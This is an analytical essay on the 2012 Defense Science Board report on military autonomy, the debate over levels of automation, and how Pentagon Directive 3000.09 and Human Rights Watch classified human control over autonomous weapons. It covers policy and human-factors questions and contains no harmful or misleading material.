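A soldier obeys orders and rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, but often decides alone whether to pull the trigger. A machine could be less than fully autonomous in the same sense and still select and attack targets by itself, so the comparison with soldiers does not imply that a human approves each shot either. The Board's claim is so broad that it is hard to think of a military machine that would disprove it.

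The Board used the phrase "in the loop" in several places without defining it. It noted that some functions of a system may need a human in the loop while the system performs others by itself. It used the same phrase for a person operating a robot's arm, for people who work through a robot at a distance, and, in one passage, for a monitoring program. The report does not contain the phrase "on the loop". It uses "out of the loop" to name an attention problem, in which an operator busy with another task suddenly has to find and fix a fault. The glossary gives only the abbreviation for it, OOTL.

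The Board used the phrase "in the loop" about weapons once, in a passage on reducing the crews of Predator and Global Hawk drones. It said it would be "essential" to keep a human in the loop to supervise operations and make critical decisions, "such as those related to weapons release". This is the nearest it came to requiring a person to approve an attack. But the Board made the point in passing, and did not repeat it among the recommendations or say what the person would have to know or do.

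In the same passage, the Board proposes that one operator manage several aircraft, although it had already explained the risk. An air traffic controller can safely handle many aircraft because each has a pilot to deal with emergencies, whereas a drone operator has to act as the pilot for all of them at once. DARPA had shown one person controlling four aircraft under normal conditions, but had not explored what happened when an aircraft failed badly or the situation suddenly changed.

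In other passages, the Board seemed to favour giving machines more freedom. It listed "overly restrictive rules of engagement" and legal issues over lethal drone strikes among the United States' self-imposed vulnerabilities. It wanted the Pentagon to prioritise ground combat robots that could counter enemy ones, and thought that letting commanders delegate decisions under the rules of engagement would be an important milestone. It thought the debate over whether robots could reason morally increased distrust and distracted from the duties of the people who design and use them. But it insisted that designers remained responsible even when they could not predict exactly what a system would do.

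In their briefing for the Defense Science Board, Murphy and Shields listed "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of unmanned systems. A supervisor who must answer for a weapon but has no time to stop it faces such a gap.

### How the press received the report

The report became public around the end of August 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) said the Board was not calling for the immediate development of Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. A trade website published the same text under Rees's name on 6 September as *Defense Science Boards Urges Greater Autonomy for Military Unmanned Systems* (2012).

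The journalist Spencer Ackerman stressed the Board's finding that people distrusted the robots they already had. He found it surprising that distrust and misunderstanding were the obstacle to more autonomy, and observed that war is not always the best place to try out unfinished technology. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith recommended Ackerman's story and quoted it at length (Goldsmith (2012), in *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*). Erwin's magazine column, *Expert advice to Pentagon*, summarised the Board's message as a complaint that "timidity and misconceptions" were hindering progress.

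Erwin's summary fits the Board's opening pages better than its chapters on design and testing, where the Board found many faults. The Federation of American Scientists gave more space to these faults, including brittleness, friendly fire and contractors' software. It also quoted the line about supervision "at some level", but not the sentence about keeping a human in the loop for weapons release. Readers of the Federation's summary would have learned that people supervise every autonomous system, but not that the Board had addressed who should decide to fire.

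The Pentagon was still using the Board's definition after news coverage of the report had ended. Almost three years after the report, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for industry by the head of the Pentagon's autonomy research group, began with the Board's definition and proposed framework.

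## Why the Board rejected levels of autonomy and what it proposed instead

The Board intended its framework to replace levels of autonomy, the scales that rank a system by how much its computer does without a person. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of 1978 are the best-known example. While the Board gathered evidence in 2010 and 2011, the armed services, and even separate groups within one service, were spending time and money on their own definitions and scales. The Board reviewed many of the resulting studies and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

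The Board thought that planning around levels of autonomy was based on a misunderstanding of how people and machines share work, and that it led to worse machines. A scale can appeal to managers because it helps them decide what to fund. If the current drone is at level 4, they can aim for level 6 with the next one and list the functions it needs to get there.

### Several levels at once

The Board pointed out that a system can be at more than one level of autonomy at the same moment. Suppose a drone is searching a valley. Software holds it on course, checks the engine and keeps the camera pointed at a road, while the crew decides where to look next and talks to troops on the ground. Designers can divide each of these functions differently between person and computer, and the division can change during the flight, for instance when the operator takes over the camera. A level can therefore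 describe only one function of the drone at a particular time.

The Board blamed the confusion more on later planners than on Sheridan. In its account, Sheridan wanted a vocabulary to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time in a mission. Planners instead assumed that a vehicle stays at one level for the whole mission and that each level is harder to build than the one below. The second assumption fails for the land mine, which is near the top of the scale but is far simpler than a program that recommends a target and waits for approval.

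The Board's objection that levels are discrete is weaker. It described autonomy instead as a continuum from complete human control to high-level supervision, but a continuum also ranks systems along a single line, so it has the same trouble with a drone that does several things at once. The Board also did not always follow its own advice. In its chapter on the uses of autonomy, it sorted space systems by "degrees of autonomy (ranging from limited to full autonomy)", although it said elsewhere that no system is fully autonomous.

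### How a scale can spoil a design

If a programme's milestones list what the computer must do, engineers will build that and may leave out work that people used to do without anyone writing it down, such as noticing that a plan no longer makes sense or telling a colleague about a change of course. The Board called these "critical, but implicit, functions". When conditions change, their absence becomes clear and the service adds staff to fill the gap. The Board thought the same focus on the machine helped to explain the poor displays that made users distrust their systems.

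The Board called a related error the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a computer can take over a person's job and leave everything else unchanged. If software flies a drone, someone still has to watch the software, maintain it and know what it will do if the radio link fails. These new jobs need different training, as experience with Patriot had shown.

The Board also thought levels made commanders more afraid of autonomy. A scale that climbs towards full autonomy suggests that people will have less and less control and encourages an "us versus the computer" attitude.

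It is uncertain how far the scales were to blame for the brittle systems the Board found. The Board also found that services were planning by levels, but it did not compare programmes that used a scale with programmes that did not. Hasty deployment and a buying process designed for hardware, which the Board also blamed, could have produced brittle systems without any scale. The argument that one vehicle can be at several levels does not depend on this evidence, because it follows from how missions work.

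### Who uses the system, and when

The Board called its replacement a "candidate" framework and expected the Pentagon to refine it. Designers would examine each system in terms of the people who use it, the phases of the mission, and the drawbacks each gain in autonomy might bring.

The cognitive echelon view covers the people. An echelon is a level of command, and the Board described three:

- The vehicle operator moves the vehicle, works its sensors and keeps an eye on its communications and condition.
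- The team leader plans the mission, changes the plan when necessary and coordinates several vehicles.
- The mission commander assesses the wider situation, plans for different scenarios and deals with contingencies.

At every echelon, designers can give a function to a person, give it to a computer or divide it between them. Writing this down shows where people are still working by hand. The Board found that most automation was at the bottom, in the vehicle. At the top, staff often matched dozens of aircraft with dozens of targets largely by hand, although each aircraft might have several possible sensors and weapons. Even 12 aircraft and 12 targets, with one aircraft for each target, allow

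12 × 11 × 10 × … × 1 = 479,001,600

different pairings. The numbers here are invented, but they show why the Board thought planning software could help a commander's staff at least as much as a pilot. The view also reminds designers that a change at one echelon affects the others. If one operator starts flying four drones, for example, the team leader has more aircraft to coordinate.

The timeline view divides a mission into initiation, implementation and termination. During initiation, software can plan routes, prepare for contingencies and handle take-off, and people can decide what they will let the machine do and set limits on it. During implementation, software can follow the route and watch for failures or changes that make the plan obsolete. At termination, it can bring the vehicle home, land it and start sorting the data.

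Most of the Pentagon's effort on autonomy had gone into flying planned routes under normal conditions. The Board saw more to gain from software that could help when a new target appears, the weather turns or the vehicle is damaged. It expected people and computers to pass the initiative back and forth as events unfolded, which a fixed level of autonomy cannot describe.

### Five trade-offs

For the third view, the Board compared autonomy to a balloon. Autonomy can expand a system's capabilities, but designers can pop the balloon by ignoring any of five trade-offs.

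| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | Benefit | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | More precise results in situations the designers understand | More brittleness |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Balanced use of computing resources | The system sticks to a wrong plan or has difficulty revising it |
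| Impact | Centralised against distributed control | Actions suited to the right echelon | High cost of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local against global views | A balance between the area covered and the detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | More trust, because the handling of risk suits the goals and the situation | Collaboration and coordination break down |

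One list in the Board's report appears to swap the descriptions of impact and perspectives. The definitions above follow the report's tables, which agree with its longer explanations.

**Fitness.** An algorithm can only be optimal for conditions that its designers have modelled. Tuning it closely to those conditions can make it worse at handling surprises. Success adds to the problem, because commanders start asking for more than the system's designers planned. The Board's example was drone surveillance. Planners had expected to keep 20 orbits going, an orbit being a position where a drone is always on watch. Demand then grew to 85 orbits, 24 hours a day, with more ambitious coverage. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. If every orbit needed that many, the total would rise from 3,400 people to 14,450:

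20 × 170 = 3,400

85 × 170 = 14,450

These figures show that demand exceeded what the original design allowed for, but not how many of the 170 people were making up for brittle software and how many the Air Force would have needed anyway to keep a drone in the air all day.

An efficient planning program saves computing time by checking only what is likely to matter. Suppose it routes a drone through a mountain pass on the assumption that the pass will be clear. If it never rechecks that assumption, it will keep the drone on that route after a storm closes the pass. Even if the operator notices, the program may not search widely enough to find a good alternative. The Board wanted software that could take account of a plan's purpose, and that would use more computing power or a different method when events no longer fitted the plan.

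The **impact** trade-off concerns where decisions are made. A drone on a stealth mission may need to make more of them on board, but with several drones, people have to keep track of what each one is doing. Too much central control leads to micromanagement, too much trust in delegation leads to surprises, and unjustified mistrust leaves useful abilities unused.

**Perspectives.** A close view of one house can distract from what is happening across the town, and a view of the whole town lacks detail. A system that collects both can overwhelm its users. According to the Board, the extra data from the Predator raised the number of analysts needed by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Those soldiers would have had no use for much of the footage, but the 5% figure still suggests that collecting more data was a poor way of getting them the part they needed.

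A machine that reliably handles short-term jobs lets people concentrate on the purpose of the mission. The Board's warning signs of a bad division of responsibility between people and machines included friendly fire, failures blamed on "human error", and units passing risk or blame to one another. The Board also wrote that "30% of the costs of operating the Predator could be reduced" if the aircraft took off and landed by itself. This could mean that operating costs would fall by 30%, or that the savings would come from activities that account for 30% of the costs, in which case the total would fall by some unknown amount up to 30%. The Board gave no breakdown to show which it meant.

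The framework gives designers good questions to ask but few ways to measure the answers. The Board said that getting fitness right would require a formal measure of brittleness. Without one, a manager cannot easily require balance in a contract or check whether the contractor has delivered it. Levels of autonomy are much easier to specify, which may help explain why people continued to use them.

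### An illustrative case: one armed drone, three loop positions

The loop phrases normally describe a weapon's use of force, but they can describe other functions in the same way. Imagine a drone looking for mobile missile launchers:

| Function | What the computer does | What the operator does | Loop position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Flies the route and steers around bad weather | Watches a map and can change the course | On the loop |
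| Target detection | Searches the video, discards most of it and sends an alert when something resembles a launcher | Sees only the alerts | Out of the loop for everything discarded |
| Weapon release | Aims at the target and waits | Approves or refuses each attack | In the loop |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, navigation would be at about level 6, because the computer acts unless the operator objects in time. Detection would be close to the top, say level 10, because nobody hears about the images the program throws away. Weapon release would be at level 5, because the computer acts only with approval. Averaging the three gives

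(6 + 10 + 5) ÷ 3 = 7

At level 7 the computer acts first and tells the person afterwards. Rating the whole aircraft at level 7 would be alarming and wrong, since this drone cannot fire without permission. Using the lowest number would hide the fact that nobody checks most of the video, and using the highest would suggest that the drone attacks on its own.

The positions can also change in flight. If the radio link fails, the drone may fly itself home, leaving the operator out of the loop for navigation. The weapon stays locked because the operator cannot send approval. A commander could also decide before take-off that the drone may attack any launcher inside a certain area without further approval. The operator would then be on or out of the loop for weapon release, even though the aircraft, its software and its crew had not changed.

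Calling this "a drone with a human in the loop" is therefore accurate only for weapon release, and only under the first set of orders. A useful label would specify the function, the phase of the mission and the source of the operator's information. The source matters because the operator in this example can reject a false alarm but can do nothing about a launcher that the program missed.

Some experimental evidence supports dividing the work this way. In one condition of an experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot kept final control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. The experimenters concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release because they perform better that way, apart from any moral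 or legal reason.

The loop categories can still be useful for weapons. The Board objected to ranking the autonomy of a whole vehicle for a whole mission. "In the loop" avoids that objection when it refers to one function, the decision to use force, at one point in time. The objection applies when people use the phrase to describe the whole aircraft.

### The case for levels

Some researchers had already moved away from a single scale before the Board criticised it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage could have its own level. The imaginary drone would then have a high level for gathering and analysing information and a low one for choosing to attack. Using separate levels answers much of the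 Board's objection. They also shared the Board's concern about substitution, writing that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

Their model still does little to explain how the profile changes during a mission, or how the automation one person uses affects someone else in the chain of command. The Board's framework is better suited to both. But the model provides a method for deciding which functions to automate and how far, while the Board mainly offered a list of things to consider.

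The argument resumed in 2018 in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The issue opened with an article by David Kaber, an engineer who had developed a scale of levels with Mica Endsley in 1999. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms Kaber discussed, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber wanted to keep levels but add to each one a description of how people behave at it, including their workload, performance and understanding of the situation. He tried this on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars.

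Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, also defended levels, but as one design choice among several. In the slides for *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, designers choose a level of autonomy for each function separately. Endsley cares about levels because of what *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the automation conundrum, which is that the more reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less able they are to take over when it fails. If that is right, designers need a way to describe how much each function leaves for the person to do.

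Christopher Wickens, who developed the 2000 model with two colleagues, also replied to Kaber. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

Other contributors were less convinced, as Kaber (2019) reported in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*. Mary Cummings thought levels had no use in design beyond classifying systems. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does what, when a designer also needs to know who could do what if circumstances changed. This objection is close to the Board's point about resilience. If both the operator and the software can steer the drone, for example, the mission can survive the failure of either, but a level based only on who is steering now would not show this.

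The sharpest criticism of levels of automation concerned the evidence for them. An earlier analysis had pooled 18 experiments and found that levels could predict how people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found that only four of the 18 had used participants other than students, and that in one of those four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. Together, the four showed little sign of the predicted effects on performance, workload or awareness of the situation.

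Jamieson and Skraaning added results from their own experiment, in which licensed operators ran a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. More automation made no difference to routine performance or workload, and the operators' awareness of the situation improved, which is the opposite of what the automation conundrum would predict. Five studies are too few to rule out the effect in complex work, especially as they used different tasks and measures. But they give reason to doubt that results from students doing simple laboratory tasks apply to the crew of an armed drone.

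Jamieson and Skraaning also gave examples of industries that had tried levels and found them unhelpful. Several airlines began with strict definitions of levels for their cockpits, then abandoned them and let pilots choose whatever combination of automated features suited the situation. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the possible combinations do not form a single ordered scale. The airlines' experience supports the Board's argument about simultaneous functions more directly than any of the laboratory studies. At a workshop on automated oil drilling in 2014, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

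Sheridan, the co-author of the original scale, suggested in a comment quoted by EE World that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He expected designing large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

The two sides were partly arguing about different uses of levels. The Board criticised levels as a plan for developing vehicles, and Jamieson and Skraaning criticised them as a way of predicting how people perform. Endsley defended them as a description of choices about particular functions. A scale can fail at the first two uses and still work for the third. Kaber came close to accepting this in 2019, recommending levels for a first sketch of who might do what, followed by other methods for detailed design, testing and operation. Some newer methods don't use numbers. Van Tuijn and colleagues, for example,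 describe "Team Design Patterns", diagrams that show how people and machines divide tasks, control and responsibility.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the Air Force Research Laboratory by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, lists the Board among the critics of levels and states that Kaber and Endsley had refuted the criticisms. "Refuted" is too strong. Kaber and Endsley showed that levels can be useful and need not apply to a whole machine, but this does not answer the Board's complaint about development plans. The committee was also partly judging the work of its own chair, Endsley, but National Academies records show that its members included Cummings, John Lee and Christopher Miller, who had all pointed out limits of levels in the 2018 exchange.

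### What became of the framework

The Pentagon adopted some of the Board's ideas, but there is little sign that it used the framework in practice. The old language was still in use in April 2014, when Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that "full autonomy for air vehicles" was well within the Air Force's technical reach and that officials expected the necessary technology in the decade after 2015.

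One slide in Bornstein's March 2015 briefing sets out all three views and repeats the Board's advice that the Pentagon "should embrace" them, which suggests that the Pentagon had not yet done so. The later slides drop the framework and divide the Pentagon's autonomy research, worth $149 million in the 2015 budget, into four technical areas: machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and machines, teams of autonomous systems, and testing.

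The Board's ideas do appear within these areas. Researchers wanted people and machines to pass authority back and forth as the situation changed, and one project let an operator either "call a play" for several drones or control them manually. But the testing group's long-term aims included a trial of "a fully autonomous system", although according to an earlier slide neither the fighter nor the machine is truly autonomous. The Board had also wanted officials to apply the framework when approving new programmes, but Bornstein was describing research, so the briefing is not evidence that anyone did.

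Later that year the Air Force published *Autonomous Horizons*, its vision of autonomy. Endsley (2015), who wrote it while finishing a term as chief scientist, unsurprisingly described the benefits of "increased levels of autonomy". Yet the vision also had much in common with the Board's. In testimony to Congress that November, the U.S. Air Force (2015) described teams in which people and machines would share goals and an understanding of the situation, and tasks would pass smoothly between them. It called this "flexible autonomy". Endsley also took the same position as the Board on weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomous Horizons*, a news item published shortly before the document came out, Endsley said there were "no plans" to remove people from weapon release, but that they would need automation to handle the volume of data.

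The argument over definitions was still going on ten years after the Board had urged the Pentagon to drop it. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, found "no shared understanding" of what autonomy was or how to apply it to drones that would fly alongside crewed aircraft. The institute said the Air Force needed a framework, and that two existing schemes were inadequate because the Pentagon's categories of unmanned aircraft did not cover autonomy and a government scale of autonomy levels did not specifically cover aircraft. It also proposed a new definition that requires an autonomous system to direct itself and adapt, which implies some machine learning. An aircraft that lands itself by following fixed rules would count as autonomous under the Board's definition but not under the institute's.

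## November 2012: the Pentagon's directive and Human Rights Watch's three categories

On 19 November 2012, four months after the Board forwarded its report, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case for banning "killer robots". On 21 November the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the first public policy by any country on weapons that choose their own targets.

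The Pentagon had been working on the directive for about 18 months, so it was not a response to the campaigners. A team of officers and civilians began developing the policy in spring 2011, according to *US killer robot policy*, an article by the physicist Mark Gubrud for ICRAC, a group that campaigns against robotic weapons.

### Did the Board's report influence the directive?

There is no direct evidence that the Board's report influenced the directive. The directive lists eight documents as references, on subjects such as buying weapons, computer security and the law of war, and the report is not among them. The Department of Defense used neither the Board's definition of autonomy nor its framework for dividing work between people and computers. Work on the directive had begun more than a year before the Board submitted its report.

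Ashton Carter commissioned the Board's study as an under secretary and signed the directive as deputy secretary. He probably knew what the Board had found, but that does not show that its findings changed the directive.

Both texts call for realistic tests, displays that operators can understand and suitable training. The directive also made the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics responsible for developing new ways to test autonomous weapons, as the Board had recommended. But each group could have learned these lessons on its own from the Patriot shootdowns. The texts also had different aims. The Board wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy of every kind, while the directive was meant to reduce the risk of weapons attacking unintended targets.

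About a week after the directive came out, the Federation of American Scientists mentioned it and the Board's report in the same short notice but did not suggest that one had led to the other. The published texts do not reveal a connection, though drafting records might.

### Two sets of definitions

Human Rights Watch was sorting robots, meaning unmanned machines that sense their surroundings and act as programmed. The Pentagon's definitions cover weapons with or without people on board. The nearest equivalents are:

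| The person's role | Human Rights Watch | Directive 3000.09 (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the command | **Human in the loop:** robots that can select targets and use force "only with a human command" | **Semi-autonomous:** a weapon "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected |
| Watches and can step in | **Human on the loop:** robots that select and attack "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions" | **Human-supervised autonomous:** an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails |
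| None after activation | **Human out of the loop:** robots "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction" | **Autonomous:** a weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" |

In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), Human Rights Watch matched the terms in the same way but noted that the last pair does not fit exactly. Its own three categories are separate, whereas the directive classes human-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. Under the directive, a weapon with a human on the loop therefore counts as autonomous, just as one with a human out of the loop does. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) welcomed this as a cautious choice, because a manufacturer cannot escape the label by adding an abort button.

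The directive's semi-autonomous category also doesn't exactly match Human Rights Watch's human-in-the-loop category. Human Rights Watch defines a robot with a human in the loop as one that uses force only on command. Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select the target, but software may then track it, rank it against other selected targets and choose when to fire.

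The Department of Defense also counted homing missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that find their target only after launch. An operator might fire such a missile at a column of ten tanks without choosing which tank it will hit. The operator has to use tactics that make it likely that only the column will be in the missile's "acquisition basket", the area it searches when its sensor switches on.

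How well this works depends partly on the flight time. Suppose an operator fires at a warship that can travel at 15 metres a second, and the missile takes 10 minutes to arrive. (The numbers are invented.) The ship could by then be anywhere within 9 kilometres of its old position, an area of

π × 9² ≈ 254 square kilometres

If the flight takes 20 minutes, the radius doubles and the area grows to about 1,018 square kilometres. The operator has selected the same ship, but on the longer flight the missile may have to pick it out from many more vessels.

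Early readers paraphrased "specific target groups" loosely. Human Rights Watch wrote "types of targets", and Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, wrote "categories" in *Out of the Loop* (2013). The difference matters because a particular column of tanks is a specific group, whereas "enemy tanks" is a type. If selecting a type were enough, almost any weapon with a list of targets in its memory would be semi-autonomous.

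Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon also differed over weak supervision. Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" for any weapon with a human out of the loop, or with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to matter. Its examples of limited supervision were a person with too little time to override the computer and a single operator overseeing a swarm of dozens of aircraft. The operator in the twelve-second example would effectively be out of the loop, even though the system is designed to have a human on it.

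Under the directive, a weapon could count as human-supervised even if that supervision was very limited. Its design must let operators stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the Pentagon set no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator. Human Rights Watch's test, which depends on how much supervision is possible in practice, is closer to what matters in an attack. It is also harder to apply, because the same weapon's category can change with the speed of each incoming missile.

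### Four weapons under both schemes

| Weapon | Human Rights Watch | Directive 3000.09 (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone, such as the Predator | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | On the loop, but outside the proposed ban | Human-supervised autonomous |
| Harpy, a drone that hunts radars | Out of the loop by definition, although *Losing Humanity* treats it only as a precursor | Autonomous |
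| Naval mine | Out of the loop | Not covered |

The Predator is the easiest to classify, because its crew selects each target and fires. The directive also bars armed drones that lose their radio link from selecting and attacking targets that an operator has not already chosen.

Human Rights Watch called the Phalanx gun "automatic" rather than fully autonomous, even though its supervisor may have only seconds to intervene. It followed the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who defined an automatic machine as one that carries out a set sequence in a structured environment, like a robot arm painting a car, and an autonomous machine as one that operates in open surroundings. Human Rights Watch also thought fixed defences against missiles and shells were less dangerous to civilians than mobile weapons that attack.

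This exception depends more on the surroundings than on the supervision, and a strait with airliners overhead is a very different setting from a car factory. *Losing Humanity* mentions the Vincennes in a footnote, but wrongly links the shootdown to Phalanx instead of the ship's missiles.

Harpy is an Israeli drone with an explosive warhead. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how it works. In its autonomous mode, Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, searching for radar signals that match those in its library. When it finds one, it homes in on the source and attacks without human approval. Its manufacturer openly calls it an autonomous weapon.

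Human Rights Watch nevertheless placed Harpy among weapons over which humans still controlled the decision to use lethal force. It stated that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although Harpy fit the organisation's own definition of one. Someone chooses Harpy's patrol area and the signals it looks for, but someone would also make those choices for the weapons that Human Rights Watch wanted to ban. The directive's semi-autonomous category depends on what the operator has selected, so it might include a Harpy sent against one known radar but would not include one that patrols for any matching radar.

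The directive excludes mines by name and makes no distinction between land and sea. Without this exclusion, a naval mine that waits for a passing ship and explodes would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon gave no reason for the exclusion.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines minor terms such as "operating state", but not what makes a level of judgment appropriate.

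Because the rule refers to commanders as well as operators, the person exercising judgment might be an officer who sends the weapon out hours before it fires. Gubrud, in the article for ICRAC, thought that the decision to dispatch a robot could be all the judgment required. Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator could manage a dozen supervised weapons and still meet the standard. Nothing in the directive answers that question. (Campaigners have proposed a rival standard, "meaningful human control".)

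In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, said it gave the Pentagon a process for thinking about and reviewing autonomous weapons, but not an overarching policy.

Other rules are more concrete. A weapon must finish an attack within the time its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions. This could prevent a weapon like Harpy from searching long after the situation has changed. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour in complex surroundings and recheck the safety features after software changes. Operators must be able to understand the display, see the weapon's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 lacked this understanding and did not realise that one would fire.

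### Which weapons needed special approval

The Department of Defense let three groups of weapons go through the normal approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, with or without lethal force;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, or a staffed base, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, provided they do not select humans as targets;
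- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of radar jamming.

Any other use required a senior review. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before troops received it. At the first stage they had to confirm five things, including a preliminary legal review and plans for realistic testing. At the second they had to confirm six, including evidence that the training, displays and tactics allowed appropriate judgment.

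The exemptions depended on a weapon's intended use as well as how it worked. Phalanx was exempt on a crewed destroyer, but the same gun defending an uncrewed boat would have needed a senior review, even with the same supervisor watching by radio, because the exemption covered only platforms with people on board. The directive does not specify whether its ban on selecting humans as targets applies to crewed aircraft, which Phalanx can fire at.

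The deputy secretary of defense could waive all of the review's requirements except the legal review in cases of "urgent military operational need", though the directive does not define "urgent".

### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that kills people could go ahead if the three officials approved it, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the text. The text therefore does not support Human Rights Watch's description of the directive as "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with possible waivers. Nor does it support the group's view that the Pentagon had recognised a basic requirement for a human in the loop when deciding to use lethal force.

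The directive looked like a ten-year moratorium partly because it would lapse in November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it. Gubrud reported for ICRAC that a Pentagon spokesman had told him such dates were routine and the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". The Pentagon reissued the policy in January 2023 with revisions that, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), did not radically change it.

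American officers made the same mistake as the campaigners. Allen's article for CSIS quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, as saying in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said something similar about lethal force against people. Allen found Pelini's error especially striking because the directive expressly exempted the kind of weapon his office was developing. Until it is corrected, such a misreading can restrict weapons more tightly than the policy does.

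### Gubrud's criticism

Gubrud's first reaction to the directive was mixed. He summed up its approach as letting machines target machines and "men target men", which at least reflected some concern about robots that attack people. By September 2013 he was much more critical. In an article for ICRAC, he argued that the directive overrode the military's long-standing resistance to giving attack decisions to software and signalled to contractors that the Pentagon was serious about autonomous weapons.

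Gubrud's main objection concerned semi-autonomous weapons, which needed no senior review even if they were meant to kill people. A robot gun could find people, track them, rank them and aim, leaving the operator only to select the target. The directive does not explain what selecting involves, and Gubrud asked whether a spoken "OK" or a gesture would do. A trivial modification would remove the operator's step. He wrote that at least three companies were already selling such systems.

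Gubrud (2015) applied the argument to the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was then entering production. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, portrayed the missile as able to fly around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship and plan its final approach, all without contact with a person. Gubrud asked officials in 2013 whether this made it autonomous and got no answer. A *New York Times* reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

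Scharre and Michael Horowitz replied that the human's decision is what matters. If a person has decided to attack a particular ship, the missile is carrying out that decision, as homing torpedoes did in the Second World War. Gubrud answered that the missile still has to decide whether the ship in front of it is the right one. It compares its sensor readings with stored data and attacks if the match is good enough. The threshold cannot be 100%, or the missile would never attack anything, so there is always some risk of hitting the wrong ship.

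Gubrud therefore proposed to call any weapon autonomous once it needs no further human intervention to complete an attack. This definition is simpler than the Pentagon's and does not depend on anyone's intentions. But it would also cover the AMRAAM and many older missiles, which Gubrud did not want to ban. A treaty would therefore need a list of exceptions, and negotiators would have to argue about that list instead of the definition. His objection to the directive is still valid, because two identical missiles can belong to different categories under the directive depending on what their operators knew when they fired.

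### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch called for a treaty and national laws against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. It expected such weapons to be possible within 20 to 30 years and wanted to act before governments had invested too much to give them up.

Its main argument rested on the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians. Fighters often wear no uniform, so soldiers have to judge what people intend. In one of the organisation's examples, a frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could understand the scene, but a robot might detect two armed people and a third running at it.

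The laws of war also include the rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An autonomous aircraft that found an enemy leader in a city would have to weigh the leader's importance, which changes during a war, against the danger to people in passing cars or a school bus. Human Rights Watch thought no program could reproduce this judgment.

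The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed a partial solution called an "ethical governor". The software would check an attack against fixed prohibitions and orders, then weigh its military value against the likely civilian harm, and block it if it failed either test. Arkin argued that robots could behave better than soldiers because they feel no anger or fear, but he accepted that it was too early to tell whether the design would work.

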